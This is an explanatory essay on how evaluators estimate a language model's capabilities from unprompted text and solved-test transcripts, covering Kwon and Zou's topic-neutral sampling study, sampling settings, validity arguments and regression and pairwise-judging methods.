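# Estimating an AI model's capability from unprompted outputs: how it is done and when it is valid

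## What counts as an unprompted output, and what it can show

To measure what a language model can do, evaluators usually give it a benchmark, a fixed list of tasks with known answers, and count how many it gets right. In a smaller body of work, researchers try to estimate capability from text the model produced when nobody was testing it, or from features of test answers that don't affect the score. Such text is plentiful and easy to collect. How much evaluators can learn from it depends on how it was produced and what they want to conclude.

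Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave sixteen openly released models short pieces of text with no topic, such as "Actually,", and recorded what the models wrote next. In one sample, a model from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family works on a programming problem about finding the cheapest route through a graph (a network of linked points), which it describes as "from the USACO (maybe)", referring to the USA Computing Olympiad, a programming contest. The model then plans a solution using dynamic programming, a technique that solves a large problem by combining stored answers to smaller ones. Less than 0.2% of the GPT-OSS family's output was about law, the lowest share among the four families in the study.

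The programming sample shows that the model produces competition-style material without being asked for it. It doesn't show that the model can solve the problem, because Kwon and Zou had such texts graded for difficulty but not for correctness, and because the problem and its solution may both have been in the training data. The near-absence of law shows even less, because a model that writes code after the word "Actually," has not attempted a legal question. Kwon and Zou warn that topic preferences "do not reliably correspond to actual task competence", and they add that GPT-OSS is not necessarily worse than the other families on legal benchmarks. They ran no legal test of their own, so that last remark is only suggestive.

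### Capability, propensity and the terms for judging an estimate

Capability, here, means what a model can do under some specified set of conditions, whether or not it usually does it. Propensity means what the model tends to do by default. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat both as dispositions, properties like the fragility of a wine glass. A glass on a shelf is fragile although nothing is happening to it, because it would break if somebody struck it hard enough. They write the quantity of interest as

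p(v | π, θ)

the probability of a behaviour v, given features π of the situation and properties θ of the system. A capability shows in how this probability changes as the task gets harder, for instance as a sum gets more digits. A propensity shows in how it changes with incentives, for instance when a user presents a harmful act as justified. (That is narrower than the sense of "propensity" used here. The topic a model picks after "Actually," is a default, but it is hard to say what incentive it answers to.) Performance on any occasion is then only a manifestation of the disposition, and a system may have a capability that it never shows.

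One striking text cannot establish whether a model has a capability under either of the following definitions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on the probability that a model solves a task. Above a lower bound δ, the model solves the task reliably; below a vanishingly small ε, the task is out of reach. The model occasionally solves tasks that fall between the two, and δ keeps lucky guesses from counting as stable capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar items. A single failed item is therefore not enough for a diagnosis, because the failure may come from ambiguous wording or an error in extracting the answer.

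An estimate's criterion is the independent measure of capability it is supposed to predict, such as the share of fresh olympiad problems the model solves. Reliability is the degree to which a score would repeat on a new sample. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from the score. A score can easily be reliable without being valid. For example, Kwon and Zou's results held up when they split their openings at random, so the share of legal text in GPT-OSS's output would probably be tiny again in a new sample, but it would still be a poor measure of legal ability.

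### Degrees of prompting, and three kinds of evidence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens so far, and a sampling rule then picks one. There is therefore always some context, even if it is only a punctuation mark, and small changes to it matter. Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, the formatting that marks whose turn it is in a conversation, because with the template, a model given "Let's think step by step." often responded only with a question about what the user would like to think through.

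Training affects what a model writes unprompted, whatever opening is chosen. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gave eight underspecified prompts to a base model (trained only to continue text) and an instruct model (trained further to follow instructions), and sampled fifty completions per prompt from each. In every domain, the instruct model's completions covered fewer distinct topics, and the most common topic made up a larger share of them. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin class the prompt and the sampling rule as background conditions of an evaluation, like the lighting in a room where an expert inspects vases. They don't count further training as a background condition, because it produces a different model.

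It is therefore best to call a text "unprompted" relative to a capability if nobody requested it in order to measure that capability. Three different kinds of evidence fit this description at least partly.

Near-unconstrained generation is text sampled from a minimal, topic-neutral opening, with no task set. Kwon and Zou sampled text this way. The model's defaults and the opening determine the subject. There is usually no right answer to compare the text with, unless the model poses a problem that somebody can check.

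A work record is the log of a model doing a real task for a user or employer, such as fixing a faulty program. The user prompted the model, often at length, but did so to get a working program, not to measure the model's capability. It is usually clear what the model was supposed to do, and sometimes clear whether it succeeded. But no evaluator chose the task, and the user may have supplied much of the solution.

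A solved-test transcript is the full text of a correct test answer, scored for how the model solved the item. It is the most heavily prompted of the three, and counts as unprompted only in that the test required a correct answer but not, for instance, efficient reasoning. The prediction methods in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) receive only transcripts of correct answers to easy items. They learn from reference models (models of known capability) how features of the answers relate to ability, then predict how well target models do on harder items.

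Interest in transcripts has grown because models now solve nearly all the items on many tests. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close together to tell apart and close to the highest score any model has reached. They found saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks. If every strong model gets every item right, their scores no longer distinguish them, but how they reached their answers still might. Harder items take time and money to write and check, and models have been improving faster than new items arrive.

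A method's success with one of these kinds of evidence does not show that it will work with another. In the transcript study, all the models faced a common pool of items, and the methods compared correct answers only with other correct answers. In near-unconstrained generation, each model is in effect writing about a different subject, so two texts may differ only in topic.

### Four claims an evaluator might make

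An evaluator may want to claim that a model can do X, that it cannot do X, that it is better at X than another model, or that it has a given level of ability at X. These claims need different evidence, and unprompted text supports some of them much better than others.

A performance is evidence that a model can do a task if it is correct, unaided and not memorised. In an example from Harding and Sharadin, a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's reply, 57, is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add, because the prompt supplied the answer. They cite Kıcıman and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard collection of cause-and-effect pairs, so its good answers on that collection were weak evidence of causal reasoning. They also imagine a model, UNIFORM, that picks every token at random. Given enough tries, it would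 produce any text, including a correct olympiad solution, but that would not show that it can program.

Random tokens are astronomically unlikely to form a long correct algorithm, so I-got-lucky explanations of the UNIFORM sort are not a serious worry for the GPT-OSS sample. Memorisation and selection are serious worries. Anyone who reads thousands of samples and shows the best one has shown only what the model does sometimes, which may fall well short of δ.

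Some researchers would object even to inferring "can" from a clean success. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) examines their rule that behaviour gives no evidence of a cognitive capability unless some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. The rule responds to a real human habit of seeing minds everywhere, and it has most force against claims about general cognitive abilities, where the same behaviour could have many causes. It has less force against a claim about behaviour, such as "can write a correct solution to unseen problems of this type", because the success is itself much of what that claim asserts.

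Unprompted outputs are much weaker evidence that a model cannot do X than that it can. Let *a* be the probability that a sample contains an attempt at X, and let *s*, the capability being estimated, be the probability that an attempt succeeds. The chance that one sample contains a success is then *a* × *s*. Suppose a model writes about law in one sample out of a thousand and does it well nine times in ten. A batch of 1,000 samples will contain no good legal text about 41% of the time, so finding none is little evidence that the model can't write it. In general, finding no successes in *n* samples puts *a* × *s* below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, but it puts no limit on *s* alone, because *a* could be arbitrarily small. A bad attempt would be better evidence of inability than no attempt, though it is still a single observation.

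*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) reviews evidence that model rankings survive changes of test better than absolute scores do. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, from new pictures, models scored about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. This is encouraging for transcript methods, where models have comparable tasks, but it doesn't show that rankings from free text are reliable. A rater model graded 68.2% of GPT-OSS's programming texts as advanced or expert, against 27.6% for Meta's Llama family, and this gap could reflect ability, the subjects each model tends to choose, or both. Harding and Sharadin add that a fair comparison puts each model in the conditions where it does best, which may well mean different prompts for different models. Giving every model the same neutral opening doesn't guarantee those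 conditions.

A claim about a model's capability level needs the most support, because it requires a scale and a calibration that still holds for that model. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* used language models as judges to compare other models' answers, including those of the first reasoning models of early 2025, which write out long working before they answer. With older models as the reference, the predictions for mathematics were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low on the study's ability scale.

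### What the model would do if set to the task

Harding and Sharadin's proposal explains most of this. Roughly, a model has a capability to do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They use the word without implying anything about mental states: a model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. More precisely, a model is able to do X if, under some set of background conditions, its attempts at X reliably succeed across many queries.

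They offer a behavioural test for whether a model is attempting X: its output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to X, and otherwise stay the same. If a model is adding when it answers "What is 23 + 34?", then replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. The model instructed to output 57 fails this test because its answer stays the same when 23 becomes 24. To evaluate a capability, one collects outputs under several sets of conditions, discards those that are not attempts, and measures the success rate among the rest.

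The asymmetry between "can" and "cannot" follows from the definition. One set of conditions that works is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it cannot means ruling out every set, and a sample drawn under one set of defaults tests almost none of them. This is why the elicitation gap, the difference between a model's default performance and its performance after a deliberate effort to draw out its best, matters so much to anyone who wants to rule a capability out. In the legal case, the procedure barely gets started because nearly every output is discarded as a non-attempt, and Harding and Sharadin caution that a verdict is less trustworthy the narrower the range of queries on which the model tries.

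The account is also hard to apply to near-unconstrained generation, because the test for an attempt involves altering the query, and here there is no query. One could take the graph problem from the GPT-OSS sample, change the costs, and give it back to the model. That would be sensible, but it would be a test, and the model's answer would no longer be an unprompted output.

Harding and Sharadin raise a standing objection to accounts of this type, including their own. If developers trained a model so thoroughly against hate speech that it never attempted any, whatever the prompt, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. They reply that the case is hypothetical, since prompts and light further training tend to bring such behaviour back. They can also use an amendment from the philosophical literature,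 which says that a model can do X only if some action is practically open to it and trying that action would lead to X. For a text model, they measure how open an action is by the probability of the strings that would count as performing it.

I think the amendment is useful to an evaluator mainly because it lets them estimate, input by input, whether a model can be brought to try a task. Legal analysis is very unlikely after "Actually," but could be likely after a legal question. Unprompted samples alone, however, cannot distinguish a model that doesn't attempt X by default from one that nothing would induce to attempt it, and the objection depends on that distinction.

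### From text to decision in four steps

The psychometrician Michael Kane's account of validity helps locate where an inference goes wrong. He holds that validity belongs to the interpretation or use of a score, not to the instrument that produced it. One lays out the argument from observation to conclusion and checks each step. The steps are scoring, which turns the text into a number or grade; generalisation, from the sample to what a much larger sample of the same sort would give; extrapolation, from there to performance elsewhere; and decision, from performance to action.

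Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt this approach to machine learning and give conditions for the last three steps. Generalisation is safe if the evaluation data are independent of the model, drawn independently from one distribution, and numerous enough. Extrapolation needs scores that stay reliable across related tasks and informative under other metrics. A decision rule must reflect the decision-maker's values, treat subgroups fairly and cause no wider harm. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's comparison of the inference to a bridge, which can collapse if one span fails, even if the others are sound.

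| Step | "GPT-OSS can solve contest problems" | "GPT-OSS is weak at law" |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Fails so far: the text has a difficulty grade, but nobody has checked the algorithm | Holds, for what it is: a labelling model sorted the texts by topic |
| Generalisation | Unknown: one chosen text gives no success rate | Probably holds: the results were stable across random splits of the openings |
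| Extrapolation | Needs success on problems that cannot have been in the training data | Fails: how often a model mentions law does not fix how well it handles law |
| Decision | Enough to justify a proper programming test | Not enough to justify skipping a legal test |

The two inferences fail at different steps, so they call for different follow-up work. An evaluator could strengthen the programming claim step by step, by running the algorithm, sampling more attempts and trying new problems. For the legal claim, a larger sample of the same kind would only make the estimate of the topic share more precise. The evaluator needs a set of legal attempts, and the quickest way to get them is to prompt the model for them.

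## Collecting the sample

To draw near-unconstrained text from a model, an evaluator has to choose the openings, the format, the sampling rule, the length limit and a way to handle repetitive output, all of which affect what the model writes. Kwon and Zou's study is a good example of these choices because they published their openings, their settings and all 256,000 samples.

### Openings

Kwon and Zou wrote 36 openings, six in each of six styles: conversational softeners ("Anyway,"), reasoning cues ("Let's break this down."), statements ("I want to learn about something."), questions ("Shall we explore something?"), the beginnings of scholarly sentences ("The findings demonstrate") and bare punctuation. The openings contain no names or topic-specific words, and they chose one at random to begin each sample.

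None of the openings specifies a topic, but some suggest a genre. Mathematics and programming were consistently among the top topics when the opening was a softener, a reasoning cue or punctuation. Scholarly openings produced more medicine and biology, presumably because a text that begins "The findings demonstrate" is often a medical paper. The overall topic shares are averages over six styles of opening, so they depend on the researchers' decision to weight the styles equally. The results were stable across random splits of the openings, but each half contained three openings of every style, so the splits didn't test whether a different mix of styles would change the shares.

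Longer instructions probably steer a model more. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six commercial models as agents, in a loop with a memory store, and told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 took up organised projects in all six of their runs, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 explored its own nature in all three of its runs. But the instructions also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and explained how it existed in cycles, which makes its own situation an obvious subject. All 18 runs used these instructions, at temperatures of 0.2 or lower, so the runs may agree mostly because similar inputs give similar outputs. In one run, o3 designed a search algorithm modelled on ant colonies, wrote a program to simulate it and listed four bugs in the program. The agent could not run code, so the run doesn't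 show whether the program works.

### The chat template

Kwon and Zou left out the chat template to see a wider range of behaviour. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that this works. The researchers gave five instruct models the same open-ended instructions with and without the template, and outputs were more diverse without it in 41 of 45 comparisons (five models on nine tasks). When they requested a random news item 1,024 times, the headlines were overwhelmingly about science with the template, but were spread across topics including sport, health and politics without it. Even putting the plain words "user" and "assistant" around the instruction reduced diversity. Raising the temperature increased diversity, but by less with the template.

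Kwon and Zou's own demonstration is weaker. They had fourteen models write a metaphor about time, and reported that with the template most answers fell into two themes, time as a river and time as a weaver, as an earlier paper had found. Without the template, the answers were more scattered on a two-dimensional plot and included mirrors, currencies and shadows. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the earlier paper's two themes. In their 750 new answers from 15 commercial models, 80.5% used the river, but the weaver came fourth at 13.6%, behind the sculptor and the pickpocket. The less common comparisons included currencies and shadows even with the template. Such plots also captured only 25% to 41% of the variation between answers. A more scattered plot is therefore poor evidence that removing the template increases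 variety, though the increase may well be real, since Schaeffer and colleagues did not test answers without a template.

Sampling without the template adds variety, but it can also change how capable a model appears. Yun and colleagues trained a small Llama model to follow instructions, then tested it with and without the template. On school mathematics problems it scored 39% with the template and 24% without. On short programming problems the scores were 16% with and 30% without, and on a broad knowledge test they were 49% both ways. An evaluator therefore can't assume that text sampled without a template understates what a model can do, or that it overstates it.

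Base models have no chat template to remove, but *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) reports that they sometimes finish an answer and then write a new instruction for themselves. The researchers cut each output where the new instruction began. Without such a rule, one sample may contain several unrelated texts.

### Temperature and length

A model gives each possible next token a raw score *z*. Sampling software turns these scores into probabilities proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a lower one concentrates them on the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads them out. Most software then discards unlikely tokens. Under the top-p rule, it keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. Kwon and Zou used *T* = 1 and *p* = 0.9, so even their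 near-unconstrained text excludes the least likely tokens at each step, which together hold roughly a tenth of the probability.

Their temperature is sensible because top-p behaves badly at higher ones. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* that a top-p of 0.9 kept a median of 2 tokens at temperature 1 and about 90,000 at temperature 2. They also ran coding agents built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on 100 real software issues. At temperature 2, the agents resolved none with top-p and 51 with a rule that keeps only tokens whose raw scores are close to the highest. At temperature 1, they resolved between 33 and 37 under every rule. A sampling rule can therefore make a capable model look incapable, so any statement about what a model failed to do should include the sampling settings. Software also differs in whether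 it applies the temperature before or after discarding tokens, which matters above temperature 1.

Very low temperatures cause a different problem, repetition loops. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports that one model produced loops at a rate of 5.9% under ordinary sampling and 26.6% when the software always chose the most likely token. Reasoning models may be especially prone to loops, which *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) attributes to training text full of backtracking and rechecking.

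Quality also falls with length. Roush and colleagues made ten models continue pieces of fiction to 16,000 tokens by disabling the end-of-text token. At temperature 1, a judge model rated the beginnings at about 5 out of 10 and the ends at about 2.5. Kwon and Zou let their models end their own texts, up to a limit of 4,096 tokens. Where repetition occurred, it began on average about 6,900 characters into GPT-OSS's texts and 6,300 into Qwen's, but only 3,000 into DeepSeek's. A limit of 1,000 tokens, very roughly 4,000 characters of English, would have hidden much of the repetition in GPT-OSS's and Qwen's texts. It would also have cut off many long solutions before they reached an answer.

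### Removing repetitive text

Kwon and Zou count a passage as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurs at least five times in a row and the repetition fills at least 5% of the output. They keep only the text before the repetition starts. This discards little useful text, because over 96% of these loops continued until the token limit.

Penalizing tokens that the model has already used is a risky way to prevent loops. Programs need to repeat themselves, so a strong penalty can damage the text that an evaluator would want to examine. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that with a penalty of 1.30, 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task ran to the maximum length with increasingly broken syntax, although a penalty of 1.15 did no harm.

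Filtering out text with high perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, would miss repeated text because it is easy to predict. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) found unexpectedly low perplexity in degenerate passages. Rules that check for exact repetition can also miss failures. For example, the repetition-penalty study includes a numbered list whose entries all become the same answer, which Kwon and Zou's rule would probably miss because the numbers change.

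### What sixteen models wrote

Kwon and Zou drew 16,000 samples from each of sixteen models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used only openly released models, because a company that hosts a model may add hidden instructions. GPT-OSS-120B labelled the samples by topic, and Kwon and Zou dropped the 3.8% it could not label. Its labels matched those of two other models on about 72% to 75% of a large subset, and the differences between model families remained whichever model labelled the samples.

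| Family | Models | Characteristic content | Programming text rated advanced or expert | Mean length of a repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 2 | Programming (27.1%), mathematics (24.6%) | 68.2% | 42 characters |
| DeepSeek | 2 | Religion (4.6%, the highest share of the four) | 56.4% | 143 characters |
| Qwen | 7 | Multiple-choice exam questions | 35.7% | 250 characters |
| Llama | 5 | Literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%), philosophy (6.7%) | 27.6% | 218 characters |

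Mathematics and programming together make up more than half of GPT-OSS's output, compared with 22.7% for Qwen and 19.9% for DeepSeek. Within these subjects, GPT-OSS tends to write about algorithm design and number theory, while the other families write more about particular programming languages (Python for Llama and Qwen, Fortran for DeepSeek) and about algebra, much of it basic.

Degenerate passages occurred in 6.8% of all samples, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. Three pieces of formatting, such as empty code blocks, made up more than half of GPT-OSS's repeated phrases, which explains why those phrases are so short. Llama sometimes repeated links to social-media accounts, and in one sample the accounts were real. Such links are a privacy problem and a reason to keep the degenerate text, but they aren't evidence of how well Llama performs a task.

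The difficulty ratings measure how advanced a model's subject matter is, which looks much more like capability but doesn't include whether the model got the subject right. Kwon and Zou had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 sort 31,732 mathematics and programming samples into four tiers. For programming, they told it to put beginners' loops in the basic tier, undergraduate data structures in the advanced tier, and contest problems and graduate-level systems in the expert tier. Nobody checked correctness, so a broken solution to a contest problem would be rated above a perfect explanation of a loop. The ratings also depend somewhat on the rater. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the rating, GPT-OSS still wrote the most advanced material, but the gaps between model families were smaller.

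An evaluator could check some of these samples for correctness afterwards by running the complete programs and verifying the solutions to mathematics problems that have a definite answer. Others will lack a full problem statement or end before the solution is complete. The checkable samples would therefore not be a random subset, and the selection might differ between models. For example, a model that often writes self-contained exercises would contribute more checkable samples than one that writes essays about mathematics.

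### Topic mix, size and competence

To compare models, Kwon and Zou computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their topic distributions. For distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M*, it is

½ D(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ D(*Q* ‖ *M*)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common, and the researchers define similarity as one minus the divergence. The 120-billion and 20-billion-parameter versions of GPT-OSS have a similarity of 0.94.

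This means a divergence of 0.06 between two models that differ sixfold in size. When Kwon and Zou split the openings into random halves and compared GPT-OSS's output on one half with its output on the other, the average divergence was 0.075. There were about 16,000 samples on each side in both comparisons. The larger model's topics thus differed from the smaller one's by no more than the topics changed with a new set of openings, so topic mix is close to useless as a guide to size, at least within this family. (The content of the texts carries somewhat more information. A simple classifier working from numerical summaries of their meaning identified the right model out of sixteen 49.6% of the time, but most of its mistakes were between close relatives that differ only in size.)

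Kwon and Zou explain well why topic preferences are an unreliable guide to competence. A prompt that sets a task steers the model towards the knowledge the task needs, whereas the output after a neutral opening follows the general distribution the model learned in training. Their law example is weak evidence for this, because the legal benchmark they cite dates from 2023, before GPT-OSS existed, and so cannot contain its scores. The comparison of the two GPT-OSS sizes is better evidence. If the larger model is more competent, then the two differ in competence while their topics are nearly the same.

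No published study seems to have compared near-unconstrained text from a set of models with those models' measured capability, though one may exist under another name. Such a study could start from Kwon and Zou's released samples and add test scores for the sixteen models. But models in the same family mostly resemble one another, so these sixteen would provide much less independent evidence than sixteen unrelated models.

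### Material that models produce only on request

*Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) shows more directly that a model's default output can omit things it is able to produce. Shigemura looked for "non-causal" solutions, in which a problem goes away through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or no mechanism at all. He gave GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro ten scenarios, each once as a story to write and once as a request for advice, and repeated the whole set five times. None of the 300 outputs contained a non-causal solution. When he explicitly asked for examples, the models supplied them in 75 of 90 trials, with success rates between 80% and 87%.

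Here *a*, the chance of an attempt, was close to zero, while *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, was high. An evaluator who read only the 300 outputs and concluded that the models could not produce such material would have been wrong. The contrast between the two conditions is enough to establish this part of the inference.

The exact figure of zero is less certain. Shigemura was the only annotator, and he coded ambiguous cases as absent. He also didn't count a solution if it could be read as "mechanistically grounded within the narrative logic", so a story resolved by a wizard's spell might not have counted. He calculated his 95% interval of 0% to 1.2% as if the 300 outputs were independent, although they came from only twenty prompts. The request also set an easier task, since it required only naming some examples of divine intervention rather than writing a good story that depends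 on one.

Shigemura also describes the absence as suppression, which he considers consistent with alignment training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour towards what its developers want. The experiment can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that writers generally avoid endings in which the problem just disappears, and people asking for help with a deadline rarely want to hear about miracles. He didn't collect human answers to the same prompts, which would show how unusual a rate near zero is, or outputs from base models, which would show whether later training lowered it. His prompts also set ordinary tasks, so the study supports a general gap between default and requested output but provides no specific evidence about text that follows a neutral opening.

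### How close unprompted text is to the training data

In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) measured how closely SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training text, reproduce that text. They cut each output into fixed-length chunks, measured each chunk's similarity to the most similar passage in the training text, and divided the result by the median similarity for human writing outside the training text. A score of 1 means the output is about as close to the training text as the human writing is, and a higher score means it is closer, so less novel.

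The models were sampled in two conditions. In the prompted condition, the model continued the first 1,000 tokens of a human document. In the unprompted condition, base models started from nothing and instruct models received a neutral instruction such as "Generate a text". Unprompted text was closer to the training data at every chunk length, especially in short chunks. It generally became more novel as chunks got longer, so the models were not simply reciting. This makes a short, impressive passage of unprompted text particularly suspect as evidence of capability.

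The size of the difference is uncertain. The human writing that set the scale came from Reddit and academic papers. It suits the prompted condition, where the models continued those same documents, but unprompted text can be about anything. Davydov and colleagues show that changing the human texts rescales the scores, although their main comparisons on one benchmark still held. Their largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the pattern holds for models hundreds of times larger, most of which have no public training text to search.

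Novelty would be a bad stand-in for capability. On benchmark questions that the models answered correctly, the smaller SmolLM2 models scored as more novel than the larger ones, even though the larger base model had 394 correct mathematics answers to analyse and the smaller one had 40. The researchers point out that nonsense is also novel. They read 50 unprompted samples from each of four SmolLM2 models and judged between 0% and 16% of them incoherent, though removing these did not change the trends. In one of their examples, a base model answers that swallowing gum is harmless and scores 4.88 for novelty, while an instruct model answers that it can block the digestive system and scores 0.51. The researchers count both answers as correct, but the reference answer is that the gum passes through, so the more novel answer looks like the worse one.

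### A sampling plan

The evaluator should define the population before sampling starts. It consists of every text that one fixed version of a model would produce from a stated, weighted list of openings, using a stated format, sampling settings and maximum length. Temperature 1 is a reasonable default. The evaluator should draw one sample with the chat template and another without it, and report them separately, because the first is closer to what users see and the second shows more variety. Results for each style of opening should also be reported separately, because an average across styles depends on how many openings of each style the evaluator happened to write. The number of samples needed depends on how much the outputs vary and how rare the behaviour of interest is.

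The evaluator should keep outputs from set tasks, including work records in which users chose the tasks, separate from the near-unconstrained sample. Within the near-unconstrained sample, the evaluator should remove repeated passages and invented turns before labelling topics, but still count the outputs that contained them. Incoherent outputs should also stay, since frequent incoherence is evidence about a model's capability. So should dull ones, because dropping them would inflate the share of impressive outputs.

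For each sample, the evaluator should record:

- the exact model version, and whether anyone has trained it further;
- the complete input, including any template or hidden instruction;
- the software, the temperature, the rule for discarding tokens and the order in which the software applied them;
- the length limit, and whether the model stopped by itself or hit the limit;
- the raw output before any cleaning, along with the cleaning rule;
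- the topic and difficulty labels, the model that assigned them and the instructions it received;
- whether the text contains a complete problem, whether anyone checked the answer and what they found;
- the closest passage in the training data, where that data is public.

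## Turning text into a capability score by regression

Evaluators usually turn sampled text into a capability estimate by fitting a regression to reference models whose capabilities are known. They extract a signal from each text, such as its length or a judge's rating, and average it over each model's texts. They then fit an equation that predicts the reference models' capabilities from their averages, and apply it to the target model's average to get the estimate.

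*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* applies four versions of this recipe to solved-test transcripts. Its capability scale, θ, comes from item response theory, which jointly estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty from the models' right and wrong answers. On the science scale, GPT-OSS-20B scores about 0 and GLM-5.2 about 1.7. The researchers measured θ on the harder items and calibrated each prediction on seven or eight reference models from the preceding six months.

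All four methods start from the same transcripts. The researchers chose up to 100 items that the three strongest reference models had all solved, spread evenly over the range of difficulty. They kept each model's first attempt at an item if it was correct. Each transcript contains the model's visible reasoning, messages and tool use, but not the original prompt.

| Method | Signal from the transcripts | Rule fitted to the reference models | Cost per half-year of models |
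|---|---|---|---|
| Counted features | 13 counts and rates | Ridge regression | Nothing |
| Embeddings | A long list of numbers representing the text | Ridge regression | A few cents |
| Ratings | A judge's score from 1 to 10 | A straight line | $2 to $7 |
| Pairwise judging | A judge's choice between two transcripts | Log odds of winning against difference in θ | $55 to $105 |

Wrong attempts are excluded, so weaker models contribute fewer transcripts, and the missing ones are probably from the harder items. This slightly distorts the first three methods. For example, a weak model's average transcript may be short partly because its longest attempts were wrong. Pairwise judging avoids the problem because it compares two models only on items both solved.

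### Features, embeddings and ratings

A short program can compute the counted features. They include the logarithms of the transcript's length and number of tool calls, and the rates per 1,000 words of first-person pronouns, hedges, self-corrections, question marks and words such as "therefore". The researchers averaged each feature over a model's transcripts to get one row of 13 numbers per model.

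Ordinary regression would pick the coefficients that make the squared prediction errors on the reference models as small as possible. With 13 features and at most eight models, infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit the reference models perfectly, and most of them would be useless for a new model. Ridge regression deals with this by adding a penalty for large coefficients. It minimises

Σ (θ_r − b₀ − Σ b_j x_rj)² + λ Σ b_j²

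where x_rj is the average of feature j for reference model r, b_j is that feature's coefficient, b₀ is a constant and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is zero, this is ordinary regression. If λ is enormous, all the coefficients shrink to almost nothing and every model gets the same prediction, the mean capability of the reference models. Values in between let a feature matter only as far as it clearly improves the fit.

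To choose λ, the researchers left out one reference model at a time, fitted the equation to the rest, and kept the value that best predicted the omitted models. Before fitting, they put the features on a common scale so that the penalty wouldn't depend on the units. Seven or eight models are still very few. The equation's predictions also have no upper limit, so a target that writes far more than any reference model can get an absurd prediction, which is roughly what happened when reasoning models first appeared.

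An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The researchers used an embedding model from the Qwen family, averaged the embeddings of each model's outputs and applied ridge regression again. This method doesn't require choosing features in advance, but it is hard to know which features the regression relies on. If one company made most of the strongest reference models, the regression could give higher capability scores to text written in that company's house style.

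For ratings, the researchers fitted a simpler equation, a straight line from a model's average rating to θ. A judge reads one correct transcript at a time and rates the model's capability from 1 to 10, where 3 stands for an average person, 6 for the top 1% of people and anything higher for performance beyond human experts. The ratings can bunch together because all the transcripts are correct answers to fairly easy questions. Suppose the reference models' average ratings ran only from 6.0 to 6.4 while their capabilities covered 1.6 units. Each tenth of a point would then correspond to 0.4 units, so a slightly lenient judge would change the estimate substantially.

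### Pairwise judging

In pairwise judging, the judge reads the task and two correct transcripts from different models. It is told that one model is more capable, and has to pick that model and explain the choice in a few sentences. It sees every pair twice, once in each order. The judge is whichever of the three strongest reference models best predicts the capabilities of left-out reference models.

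The researchers compared every target with every reference model, and the reference models with each other. Eight targets and eight reference models make 92 pairs. With up to 100 items per pair, each judged in both orders, that is up to 18,400 verdicts in one domain. Rating the same transcripts one by one would take at most 1,600 ratings, which explains most of the difference in cost.

The conversion from verdicts to capability starts with the log odds of winning. If model m wins w out of n comparisons with model o on some benchmark, then

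ℓ(m, o) = log((w + 1)/(n − w + 1))

This is zero if the two models win equally often and positive if m wins more. Without the 1 added to each count, a model that won every comparison would have infinite log odds. With it, winning every comparison gives a higher value when there are more comparisons. Winning 3 out of 3 gives 1.39, and winning 30 out of 30 gives 3.43.

The next step assumes that the log odds are proportional to the difference in capability. For two reference models r and r′, whose capabilities are known,

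ℓ(r, r′) = k × (θ_r − θ_r′)

The number k is the judge's sensitivity. At k = 0.8, a model that is one unit better wins about 69% of the time, and at k = 0 the verdicts carry no information about capability. The researchers estimated k separately for each benchmark by fitting a straight line to the pairs of reference models. They dropped any benchmark where the estimated k was zero or negative, because the judge did no better than chance or tended to pick the weaker model.

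Once k is known, the same equation works in reverse. Each comparison of the target m with a reference model r gives an estimate of the target's capability:

θ_r + ℓ(m, r)/k

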